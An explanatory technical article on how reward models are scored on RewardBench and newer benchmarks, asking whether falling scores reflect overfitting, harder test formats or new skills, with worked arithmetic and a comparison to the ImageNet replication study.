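# Overfitting of reward models to public benchmarks: why scores fall on newer tests and what that means for calibration

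## What reward models do and how RewardBench scores them

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for better answers. Developers of language models use that number in place of human judgment when they need far more judgments than people could supply. Researchers test reward models on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with answers of known quality. The most widely used is RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in March 2024. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues found in *RewardBench 2* (2025) that leading models on RewardBench score at least 20 points lower on a 2025 successor. A drop like that could come from a harder test, or from developers tuning models too closely to the old one. The two explanations lead to different decisions about how far to trust a reward model and the confidence that comes with its choices.

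### Reward models, judges and verifiers

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People first compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, which is called the "chosen" answer; the other is called the "rejected" answer. To make the reward model, developers copy the language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train the copy on these pairs. The original model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

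Developers can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N sampling, they generate N answers to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Some developers use reward models to sort training data. For *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled about 82,000 preference pairs to train new reward models. An older reward model, ArmoRM, had labelled nearly three quarters of those pairs. It scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Mistakes in ArmoRM's scores could therefore pass into the new models.

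A judge does a similar job by writing a comparison or rating of answers as text. It is a general language model, sometimes trained further for the task. It can explain its verdict, but it needs more computation per comparison than a reward model and often needs a prompt tailored to the model used.

A verifier decides whether an answer, or a step in it, is correct. Often it is a short program. One line of code can check whether an answer follows the instruction "Answer without the letter u", an example from Malik and colleagues. Nobody can write such a program for a letter of condolence, so tasks like that still need reward models and judges. A verifier can also be a trained model, which makes errors like any other model. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues note in the peer-reviewed *RewardBench* (2025) that training against verifiable rewards has become much more common.

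### Why only score differences carry meaning

A preference pair records which answer won and nothing about by how much, so developers need a rule that turns two scores into a probability of winning. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B))$$

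Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. The right-hand form follows from dividing top and bottom by e^(r(A)). Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(\text{rejected}) - r(\text{chosen})}\right)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made.

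Suppose the prompt is a question about the capital of Australia. Answer A names Canberra and scores 2.0; answer B names Sydney and scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model gives A a probability of 0.82, and the loss on this pair is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70. The slope of the loss equals the probability the model gives the rejected answer, so the wrong ordering produces a gradient about four and a half times as large (0.82 against 0.18).

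Adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference at 1.5, the probability at 0.82 and the loss at 0.20. The two versions are equivalent in training, so a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so a model's scores for an answer about Australia and an answer about tax law need not be on the same scale. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) plotted the scores that many open reward models gave to the same test items. The distributions varied widely in shape and range, and few were centred near zero.

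The same cancellation appears in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A DPO model contains an implicit reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here π is the probability of answer y to prompt x under the trained model, π_ref is its probability under the model before DPO, and β is a constant. The term with Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt, which makes it possible to test DPO models as reward models.

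Doubling the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the model's confidence. With scores of 4.0 and 1.0, the difference is 3.0 and the confidence rises from 82% to 95%. The same answer wins, so a test that only counts winners gives the same result. Knowing which figure to believe requires measuring calibration, which RewardBench does not do. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the judgments to which it gives 80% confidence.

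### What is in RewardBench

RewardBench measures pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Random guessing scores 50%. The main set has 2,985 pairs in four categories.

| Category | Pairs | Where the prompts come from | What separates the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval, MT-Bench | A strong model's answer against a weaker model's, or a high rating against a low one |
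| Chat Hard | 456 | MT-Bench, LLMBar | Mostly a sound answer against a fluent one that misses the instruction; some close ratings |
| Safety | 740 | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer, Ai2's own refusal data | A refusal against a harmful answer; for 250 harmless prompts, an answer against a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | HumanEvalPack (984 coding pairs), PRM800K (447 maths pairs) | Working code against buggy code; a reference solution against a model's wrong one |

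Most of this material was already public, including AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which test chatbots, and LLMBar, a set of trick questions for judges. The answers came from models of very different strength. In the easiest Chat subset, the chosen answers come from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. In the coding pairs, the two versions often differ by one or two tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

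Except in a few subsets, Lambert and colleagues built each pair so that one answer should be better for a reason anyone could check, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other, rather than asking people to vote. They then verified the pairs by hand. They told checkers to prefer fewer items over contradictory ones, and not to skip a pair just because the choice was hard. This step removed about a tenth of the MT-Bench answers. The leaderboard's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, lists 5,123 candidate pairs before filtering.

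RewardBench has a clear advantage over older test sets because a good reward model should in principle reach 100% accuracy on it. The older sets consist of human votes, and annotators disagree so often that accuracy peaks between 60% and 70%.

Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the format of some RewardBench items, especially in Reasoning, may give the answer away. This seems to have happened in the maths pairs. In their results, a reward model with only 1.4 billion parameters scored 95.1% on these pairs, while GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, scored 67.3%. Skill at mathematics is unlikely to explain that gap. The chosen solutions are references and the rejected ones come from a language model, so a difference in style could be enough to tell them apart.

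Averaging takes several steps. Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety every pair counts equally. In Reasoning, the maths pairs get extra weight so that maths and code count the same. A fifth section, Prior Sets, averages four of the older human-vote test sets and enters the overall score at half weight. For ArmoRM, the leader in the June 2024 results, the sum is:

$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = 89.0$$

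RewardBench's total averages a model's scores on Chat, Chat Hard, Safety, Reasoning and Prior Sets. Chat Hard, with 456 pairs, therefore affects the total as much as Reasoning, with 1,431. Some judges have no result on Prior Sets, so their totals average only the four main categories. This raises their totals, because almost every model does badly on Prior Sets. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's total of 88.1 is 0.9 points below ArmoRM's 89.0, but the gap is 2.7 points on the four main categories, where ArmoRM has 90.8.

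### How it became the standard, and how fast scores rose

RewardBench had no competing benchmark when it appeared. Popular new preference datasets, such as UltraFeedback, came without test sets, so developers had been checking their reward models against older human-vote data, on which the highest achievable accuracy was low. The launch post, Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), offered results for more than 30 models, open code and data, and a public leaderboard open to anyone's submissions. The code evaluated ordinary reward models and DPO models with the same procedure, and later added LLM judges. The leaderboard ranked them all by a single number.

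Top RewardBench scores rose quickly. Starling-RM-34B led in March 2024 with 81.5, and ArmoRM led in June with 89.0. By October, according to Liu and colleagues, their Skywork-Reward models held first and seventh place, and many other top models had trained on their data. Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a top score of 97.8 for a later Skywork model. This second-hand figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because it is almost certainly an average of the four main categories alone. Under the half-weight rule, even a model with perfect scores in those categories would need about 80 on Prior Sets to reach 97.8, and no leading model in the 2024 tables scored that high on Prior Sets. Averaged over the four main categories, the leaders scored 84.0 in March 2024 and 90.8 in June, so the top model's error rate has fallen from 16% to about 2%.

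### Four things that can separate a score from real use

Overfitting to a benchmark happens when training on it or using it to select models raises scores on it, but the gain does not carry over to new data that tests the same skill. People often use "overfitting" or "contamination" for several different problems that need different checks.

Contamination in the strict sense means that the training data contains the benchmark's own prompts or answers. For example, a test might pair a Python function for finding a median with a broken copy. If a developer scrapes a coding site where somebody has posted both with their labels, a reward model trained on that data can get the pair right from memory. Lambert and colleagues themselves warned that a model might have trained directly on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench data.

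Benchmark-like data contains no test items but comes from the same method or the same sources as the test. For example, a developer might take 10,000 new functions, change one token in each so that it fails, and train a model on the working and broken versions. The model may become better at finding bugs in general, or only at finding one-token edits. In the second case it has overfit, and the gain will vanish on a test where the wrong programs use a wrong method from the start. This is a practical worry for Prior Sets, whose matching training sets are public. The leaderboard's page on Hugging Face gives this as the reason for their half weight, which is meant to guard against gaming. UltraRM-13B, which had trained on those sets, had the best Prior Sets score among the top 20 models of March 2024 (77.2) and the worst Safety score (45.8).

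Picking the best model by its test score inflates that score even when no test data has leaked into training. Suppose a team trains 40 versions of a reward model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and publishes the best score on a test the size of Chat Hard. Chance alone moves each score by about 1.4 points (one standard error), so if the versions made their mistakes independently, the best would score about 93%. Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller, but the published score would still be too high.

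Distribution shift is a difference between the prompts and answers in a model's training or test data and those it is used on. A law firm might choose a reward model that scored 92% on short chat answers and use it to rank twenty-page contracts. The model may do badly on the contracts even if its 92% owed nothing to overfitting. ArmoRM often rated answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters above answers from Llama models with 70 billion. Liu and colleagues suspected that a distribution shift in the larger models' answers was the cause, but they did not test this. They manually subtracted 0.1 from every score for the smaller model.

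## How far scores fall on newer benchmarks

Any of these four problems could leave a model with a high RewardBench score and a much lower one on fresh data. Almost every model scores lower on the successor benchmarks that researchers have published since late 2024. The drop varies a lot between benchmarks, and the models that lead on RewardBench don't always lead on the newer benchmarks.

### The construction of RewardBench 2

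RewardBench took most of its prompts from public tests of chatbots. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues drew about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs that users agreed to share. They sorted the queries by topic, kept around 3,000 good ones, and cut the set to 1,865 by hand. The safety prompts come from CoCoNot, an existing dataset of requests that a chatbot should refuse at least in part. The team wrote its own prompts for the Ties domain, with some help from language models.

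They also made sure that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty widely used tests of language models, to keep reward-model scores independent of the tests that people later run on the finished chatbot. If a reward-model benchmark borrows its questions from a maths test, high scores on both prove little. The check did not cover the preference data used to train reward models, although the unreleased prompts seem unlikely to have leaked before publication.

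| Domain | Prompts | Correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors, some of them planted |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added rule, such as an emoji after every sentence | Break the rule |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right result | Reach a wrong one |
| Safety | 450 | Declines the request | Comply with it |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
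| Ties | 102 | Several equally good ones | Many |

Outside the Ties subset, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones. In one Math prompt, the user asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct answer calls it acute and scalene. All three wrong answers call it obtuse, two of them because they claim 80 is greater than 90. A reward model gets the point only if it scores the correct answer above all three wrong ones, so random guessing gives 25%, compared with 50% on RewardBench.

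Some labels are more reliable than others. In Precise Instruction Following, short programs check whether an answer obeys the rule, and all four answers come from the same language model so that they are about equally good in other respects. Malik and colleagues checked every Math and Safety item by hand. For Factuality, they used GPT-4o to sort answers into accurate and inaccurate, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate of each four. They discarded the items where the two models disagreed, about 30%, and spot-checked the rest. Both models can make the same mistake, so some wrong labels probably remain, and a perfect scorer might not reach 100%.

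The Factuality domain could also have been harder. Some of its wrong answers come from models told to insert subtle errors, and others contain errors that models made unprompted. Reward models caught the inserted errors more easily, but the team used both kinds because unprompted errors alone would have left too few items.

The total is a plain average of the six domains, so a small domain counts as much as a large one. (Ties has its own scoring rule, which also depends on the size of score differences.) One prompt in Precise Instruction Following moves a model's total by 0.10 points, while one in Focus moves it by 0.03. Precise Instruction Following has only 160 prompts, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 4 points, and small differences between models in that domain mean very little.

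### RM-Bench, RMB, JudgeBench and PPE

RM-Bench consists of pairs of answers to prompts in chat, code, maths and safety. The two answers can differ by as little as one word that makes one of them wrong. Each answer is written in three styles, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. According to *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on training judges, RM-Bench targets two failures that RewardBench rarely exposes: missing a subtle error and preferring the more polished answer.

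RMB covers 49 kinds of real-world task, grouped under helpfulness and harmlessness, and includes both pairs and larger sets of answers. GPT-4 rated the answers against principles specific to each query, and people then checked the results. A high score on RMB therefore partly reflects agreement with GPT-4.

JudgeBench uses pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, to questions from hard tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. It was designed for judges, but it can also be used to test a reward model by scoring each answer separately.

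Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts. PPE Preference contains about 16,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. PPE Correctness takes its prompts from five existing tests with checkable answers, including MATH and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It includes 32 answers to each prompt, so researchers can test reward models on pairs of answers or on best-of-N sampling, where the model picks the best of several answers.

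There are also many narrower tests, such as those for typos, web agents, or long research reports (*DeepResearch RewardBench*, 2026). RewardBench 2 and the four tests above have become the usual set. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used exactly these five to evaluate a new type of reward model.

### Eight models on seven tests

The fullest comparison is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which lists two dozen older reward models, several judges and its own new models. PPE counts as two tests in the paper's results. The table shows six of the reward models and two of the judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

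| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 76.7 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 53.4 | 65.9 | 57.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 69.4 | 67.6 | 66.5 |
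| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 64.6 | 69.2 | 59.7 |
| InternLM2-20B | 90.2 | 56.3 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 62.9 | 72.1 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 73.8 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 70.6 | 74.5 | 64.8 |

All eight reward models score lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, with drops ranging from 12 points for the new Skywork model to 34 for InternLM2-20B. INF-ORM, QRM-Gemma and the older Skywork model drop 18 or 19 points. These three drops are slightly smaller than the "20 or more" that Malik and colleagues give for leading models in their introduction, and closer to the average of about 20 in their abstract.

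The ranking also changes on some tests. The older Skywork model beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 10 points on RewardBench and by almost 11 on RewardBench 2, but it trails Claude by 7 points on RM-Bench and PPE Correctness and by 4 on PPE Preference. Its results against GPT-4o follow much the same pattern.

InternLM2-20B has the lowest RewardBench 2 score in the table by 8 points, but it beats the older Skywork model on RM-Bench, 72.1 to 67.6. The Skywork model's weak RM-Bench result is probably not a fluke of one training run, since *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports an average of 66.9 for a separate, smaller Gemma model trained on Skywork's public preference data. Most of that model's errors were on the hardest pairs.

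QRM-Gemma-2-27B has the oddest results. It predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, while most reward models predict a single score. On RewardBench and RewardBench 2 it does about as well as the older Skywork model, which also builds on Gemma 2 27B. But it scores 52.3 on PPE Preference, barely above guessing, and trails the Skywork model by 16 points on RMB. These results could come from an error in running the model, so they need an independent rerun before anyone draws strong conclusions from them.

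Judges can also score lower on newer benchmarks. EvalPlanner, a trained judge built on Llama 3.1 70B, scores 93.9 on RewardBench and 80.0 on RM-Bench, but only 50.9 on JudgeBench.

The PPE Preference column should be read differently from the rest because its labels are people's votes, and disagreement among voters limits the achievable score, as it does on RewardBench's Prior Sets. A score of 64 may therefore be closer to the maximum than it looks, though the maximum must be at least 77.3, which the new Skywork model reaches.

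### What a gain on RewardBench brought elsewhere

Liu and colleagues also plotted the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open reward models against their average on seven newer tests, a set that overlaps with the one in the table. Models with higher RewardBench scores generally did better on the newer tests, but between about 80 and the low 90s, a higher RewardBench score did not consistently come with a higher average.

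Their full results make it possible to see where the gains went missing. They list 24 older reward models, of which 10 score below 90 on RewardBench and 14 score above. These are the simple averages for each group:

| Test | 10 models below 90 on RewardBench | 14 models above 90 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.7 | 93.1 | +8.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 55.9 | 71.7 | +15.8 |
| Average of the other five tests | 63.1 | 64.4 | +1.3 |

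The models that improved on RewardBench improved even more on RewardBench 2, where random guessing earns a lower score and scores can therefore spread out more. They gained almost nothing on the other five tests. Removing the worst model from each group leaves the difference at 1.3 points, so one very weak model in each group doesn't explain it.

ArmoRM allows a closer comparison because its developers built it by adding a more elaborate scoring layer to an existing reward model, FsfairX. ArmoRM scored higher than FsfairX on RewardBench (90.4, up from 84.7) and RewardBench 2 (66.5, up from 62.9), but lower on the other five tests, by between 0.2 points on JudgeBench and 5.6 on RMB. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that none of the Gemma 27B models with modified training losses beat the older Skywork model on average across the seven tests, though they limit this claim to that family of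 models.

The 31 models are not independent pieces of evidence. Of the top 20 on RewardBench, 16 use the same base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. If that base model or data has a weakness, it will show up repeatedly in the plot. Liu and colleagues also have a stake in the result, since they present the stagnation of older models as the reason for building their new dataset.

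The benchmarks appear to agree more closely on a set of 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a straight rising line, was 0.97 between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 and 0.98 between RewardBench and RM-Bench. Much of this agreement comes from three models that the team deliberately spoiled by training them on reversed preferences, one of which scored 21.9 on RewardBench. Any reasonable test will put such models at the bottom, which raises the correlation. Without them, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.90 between RewardBench and RewardBench 2, but only about 0.69 between RewardBench and RM-Bench. Fourteen models is a small sample, but the older models showed the same pattern, with RewardBench predicting RewardBench 2 scores fairly well and RM-Bench scores less well.

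Among models that other developers trained, Malik and colleagues found a weaker correlation between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 than among their own.

### The best scores in 2026

Malik and colleagues published RewardBench 2 at the ICLR conference in 2026, and it is still in active use. These are some of the best published results, along with a 2026 judge's scores before and after its developers gave it extra guidance.

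| Scorer | Precise instruction following | Math | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 67.8 | 83.1 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 97.3 | 99.2 | 86.5 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
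| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 70.7 | 69.1 | not run | 68.0 | 88.6 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with guidance | 76.1 | 84.7 | 84.4 | not run | 96.4 | 92.3 | 86.8 |

Liu and colleagues, who developed the new Skywork model, measured the 86.5 themselves on an experimental version. Malik and colleagues also list the regular version, at 84.1. The two closed models in the table date from 2025, and published scores for newer flagships from the large American companies are hard to find. Those companies' best current models may well score above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.5.

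The two DeepSeek rows come from *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026). For each domain, the researchers had a language model write judging instructions based on 100 benchmark items and their correct answers. They tried several versions on those same items, kept the best, and tested it on the remaining items. With the instructions in its prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 68.3 to 86.8. On RewardBench, the same method raised its score from 89.7 to 93.8.

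The 86.8 isn't directly comparable with the 86.5 above it because it leaves out Ties. On the other five domains, the experimental Skywork model would average 87.1. The judge also had instructions distilled from the benchmark's items, so part of the gain may come from learning how this benchmark labels answers. Safety, where the right answer depends on a policy about what to refuse, rose by 28 points. The test sets are also small. Precise Instruction Following had only 60 items left after the 100 used for the instructions, so its 76.1 could easily be off by 5 points.

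The best full-benchmark score is 13.5 points below the maximum, and very little of that gap is in Safety or Focus. Precise Instruction Following accounts for 40% of the points the experimental Skywork model misses. Combining the best full-test result in each domain from any model would still give a score of only about 89.

Some of the other newer tests leave less room for improvement. On RM-Bench the experimental Skywork model scores 96.0, higher than the older Skywork model's score on RewardBench. It scores 89.3 on RMB, 87.2 on PPE Correctness and 79.8 on PPE Preference. On JudgeBench it scores 83.4, second to OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, used as a judge. Liu and colleagues list o3-mini at 86.2 on its high effort setting and 74.8 on its low one.

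## Separating a harder test from overfitting

The older Skywork model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, scores 94.3 on RewardBench and 75.3 on RewardBench 2. In their 2024 paper, its developers, Liu and colleagues, mentioned an unreleased version that reached 96.8 on RewardBench. They wrote that it was unclear whether such high scores came from overfitting or from better reward signals.

Much of the 19-point drop comes from changes in the test rather than overfitting. On RewardBench 2, a model has to beat three wrong answers instead of one, and half of the domains test skills that RewardBench barely covered. These changes could lower any model's score, even if its developers had never looked at RewardBench.

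### What the best-of-four format costs

Suppose a reward model ranks a pair correctly with probability p, and its three comparisons on each prompt are independent, like three tosses of a weighted coin. It puts the correct answer first only if it wins all three:

$$P(\text{correct answer first}) = p \times p \times p = p^3$$

With the older Skywork model's RewardBench score as p, this gives 0.943³ = 0.839. The change of format alone would take the model from 94.3 to 83.9, a loss of 10.4 points, and leave 8.6 points to explain. This is an illustration and not a measurement, because it assumes that each pair of answers on the new test is exactly as hard as a pair on the old one. Here is the same arithmetic for several scorers:

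| Scorer | RewardBench | Cubed | RewardBench 2, observed | Observed minus cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 89.6 | 84.1 | −5.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 86.0 | 76.5 | −9.5 |
| Older Skywork model | 94.3 | 83.9 | 75.3 | −8.6 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 73.9 | 66.5 | −7.4 |
| InternLM2-20B | 90.2 | 73.4 | 56.3 | −17.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 65.2 | 64.9 | −0.3 |
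| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 59.7 | 64.7 | +5.0 |

The independence assumption is wrong, and for reward models it almost certainly overstates how much the format lowers scores. All three comparisons on a prompt involve the same correct answer, so a model that underrates that answer will tend to lose all three. For example, a random guesser wins half of its pairs, so independence predicts that it will pick the correct answer out of four 12.5% of the time (one half cubed), but it actually does so 25% of the time.

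Uneven difficulty has the same effect. A model that always succeeds on 94.3% of prompts and always fails on the other 5.7% would also have a best-of-four accuracy of 94.3%, so the format would not lower its score. More generally, if q is the chance of winning one comparison on a given prompt, and the wrong answers to that prompt are about equally hard to reject, best-of-four accuracy is the average of q³ over all prompts. That average is never lower than the cube of the average q. GPT-4o's RewardBench category scores range from 76.1 on Chat Hard to 96.1 on Chat, and cubing each score before averaging gives 66.5, while cubing the average gives 65.2.

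Under these assumptions, the change in format explains at most 10.4 points of the older Skywork model's drop. It could explain slightly more only if the model's errors tended to fall on different prompts. If no prompt contained more than one error, accuracy would be 100 − 3 × 5.7 = 82.9%, so at least 7.6 points of the drop come from something other than the format (leaving aside Ties, which has its own scoring rule).

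Each prompt that the model fails contains between one and three lost comparisons, so a score of 75.3% puts the model's pairwise accuracy on the new items between 75.3% and 91.8%. Running the model and counting each comparison separately would give the exact figure.

The formula suits judges poorly. Malik and colleagues prompted them in two ways and reported whichever score was better. In one, the judge sees all four answers together and picks the best, so it makes a single decision instead of three comparisons whose accuracies could be multiplied. In the other, it rates each answer separately from 1 to 10. Judges often gave several answers the same rating, and a two-way tie at the top earned half a point, a three-way tie a third. GPT-4o's near-perfect match with the formula is probably a coincidence, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats the formula's prediction by 5 points.

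*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) allows a fairer measure of the format effect because it uses both formats on the same material. Liu and colleagues report that the older Skywork model scores 61.5 on RMB's best-of-N part and 69.4 overall, while GPT-4o scores 66.1 and 73.8. If the overall score weights the two formats equally, their pairwise scores must be about 77 and 82, so the harder format lowers each model's score by 15 or 16 points. The new 8B Skywork model, which is much more accurate, loses only about 8. The harder format therefore does lower scores, but the drop shrinks as accuracy rises, and on RMB it is about the same for the older Skywork model as for GPT-4o.

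### Where the older Skywork model loses its points

RewardBench 2's total is a plain average of six domains, so it's easy to see how much each one contributes to the drop from 94.3. Three of the domains have rough counterparts in RewardBench.

| RewardBench 2 domain | Score | Closest RewardBench category | Score there | Contribution to the 19.0-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 91.7 | Chat Hard | 89.9 | 0.4 |
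| Safety | 96.9 | Safety | 93.0 | −0.4 |
| Math | 67.2 | Reasoning | 98.1 | 4.5 |
| Factuality | 76.7 | none | – | 2.9 |
| Ties | 81.8 | none | – | 2.1 |
| Precise instruction following | 37.5 | none | – | 9.5 |

Precise Instruction Following alone accounts for half of the drop, and the three new domains together account for just over three quarters. A low score on a skill that the old benchmark never measured isn't evidence of overfitting, although it may matter a lot to someone who needs that skill.

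Low scores on precise instructions are also normal. Malik and colleagues list 18 of their own reward models, built from seven base models and several mixtures of training data, and these score between 31.9 and 45.0 in that domain. The older Skywork model's 37.5 is in the middle of that range. Most reward models seem to be bad at checking whether an answer follows a precise instruction, whether or not their developers used RewardBench.

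The model scores higher on Focus and Safety than on the corresponding parts of RewardBench, despite the stricter format. Memorised RewardBench prompts can't explain its 91.7 on Focus, because the Focus prompts are new. But the team made the wrong answers in Focus by following LLMBar, the set of trick questions behind much of Chat Hard. A language model rewrites the prompt slightly, and an answer to the rewritten prompt becomes a wrong answer to the original. A reward model that has learned to spot this kind of wrong answer will do well on both tests, but might still miss an answer that goes off topic in some other way.

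The Safety result calls for similar caution. RewardBench also penalises needless refusals, but in RewardBench 2's Safety domain the correct answer is always a refusal. A reward model that generally favours refusals would benefit from this change.

Math is the only related domain with a large fall, and the format explains little of it. Cubing 98.1% gives 94.4%, which leaves about 27 points unexplained. The scores aren't fully comparable, because half of the Reasoning score comes from code. In the math half, reward models may also be able to recognize the reference solutions by their style. In RewardBench 2, all four solutions come from language models, and the problems range from school geometry to university chemistry and combinatorics.

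A giveaway in the test raises scores even for models not tuned to it, so a fall after its removal doesn't necessarily indicate overfitting. The older Skywork model's 67.2 is also an ordinary score, since Malik and colleagues' own 18 models range from 57.9 to 71.6 on Math. The 98.1 is unusual and probably overstated the model's skill at mathematics from the start.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

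The classic case of a large drop on a fresh test comes from image recognition. For almost a decade, researchers had compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, often adjusting their models to do better on the same test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs of a similar age from the same website, Flickr, and paid crowdworkers to check the labels using instructions modelled on the originals.

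Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best classifier went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues divided the possible causes into three:

- the adaptivity gap, meaning how far tuning to the old test images had inflated scores on them
- the distribution gap, meaning a systematic difference between the old images and the new ones
- random sampling error, which was at most about 1 point with 10,000 new images.

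Comparing scores across a long series of models can separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, which a single model's scores can't do. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if tuning had produced their gains, those gains should have shrunk on the new test. Instead, each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, it came with 1.7. Rankings also hardly changed, with the top ImageNet model falling to third place and the models in 21st, 30th and 64th place keeping their positions.

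Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and showed that a small change in how images are selected can cause this. They built three test sets of correctly labeled photographs from the same pool, varying only how often crowdworkers had to agree that a photograph matched its label. Average accuracy fell 11.8 points on the version closest to the original procedure and rose 2.1 points on the version with the highest agreement.

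Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the gap to a statistical error, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Recht and colleagues had matched the old and new images for difficulty using the share of crowdworkers who accepted each label, but this share was noisy because only about ten workers saw each image. The new pool contained more confusing photographs than ImageNet did, so a new image's high share was more likely to be due to chance. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average share was 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for the error, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

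A simple model explains why a harder test can leave a ranking alone. Recht and colleagues gave each classifier a skill level s, and let the difficulty of the images follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier's accuracy is then:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. Raising μ lowers every model's accuracy, but the model with the higher s stays ahead on every test. If two tests measure the same single skill, a difference in difficulty can't change the models' order, except by chance. A changed order means that the tests measure partly different things, or that some models had an advantage on one test that didn't carry over to the other.

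Recht and colleagues point out that the method cannot detect tuning to the old test if it inflated every model's score by the same amount. The rankings and the gains would look the same as without that inflation.

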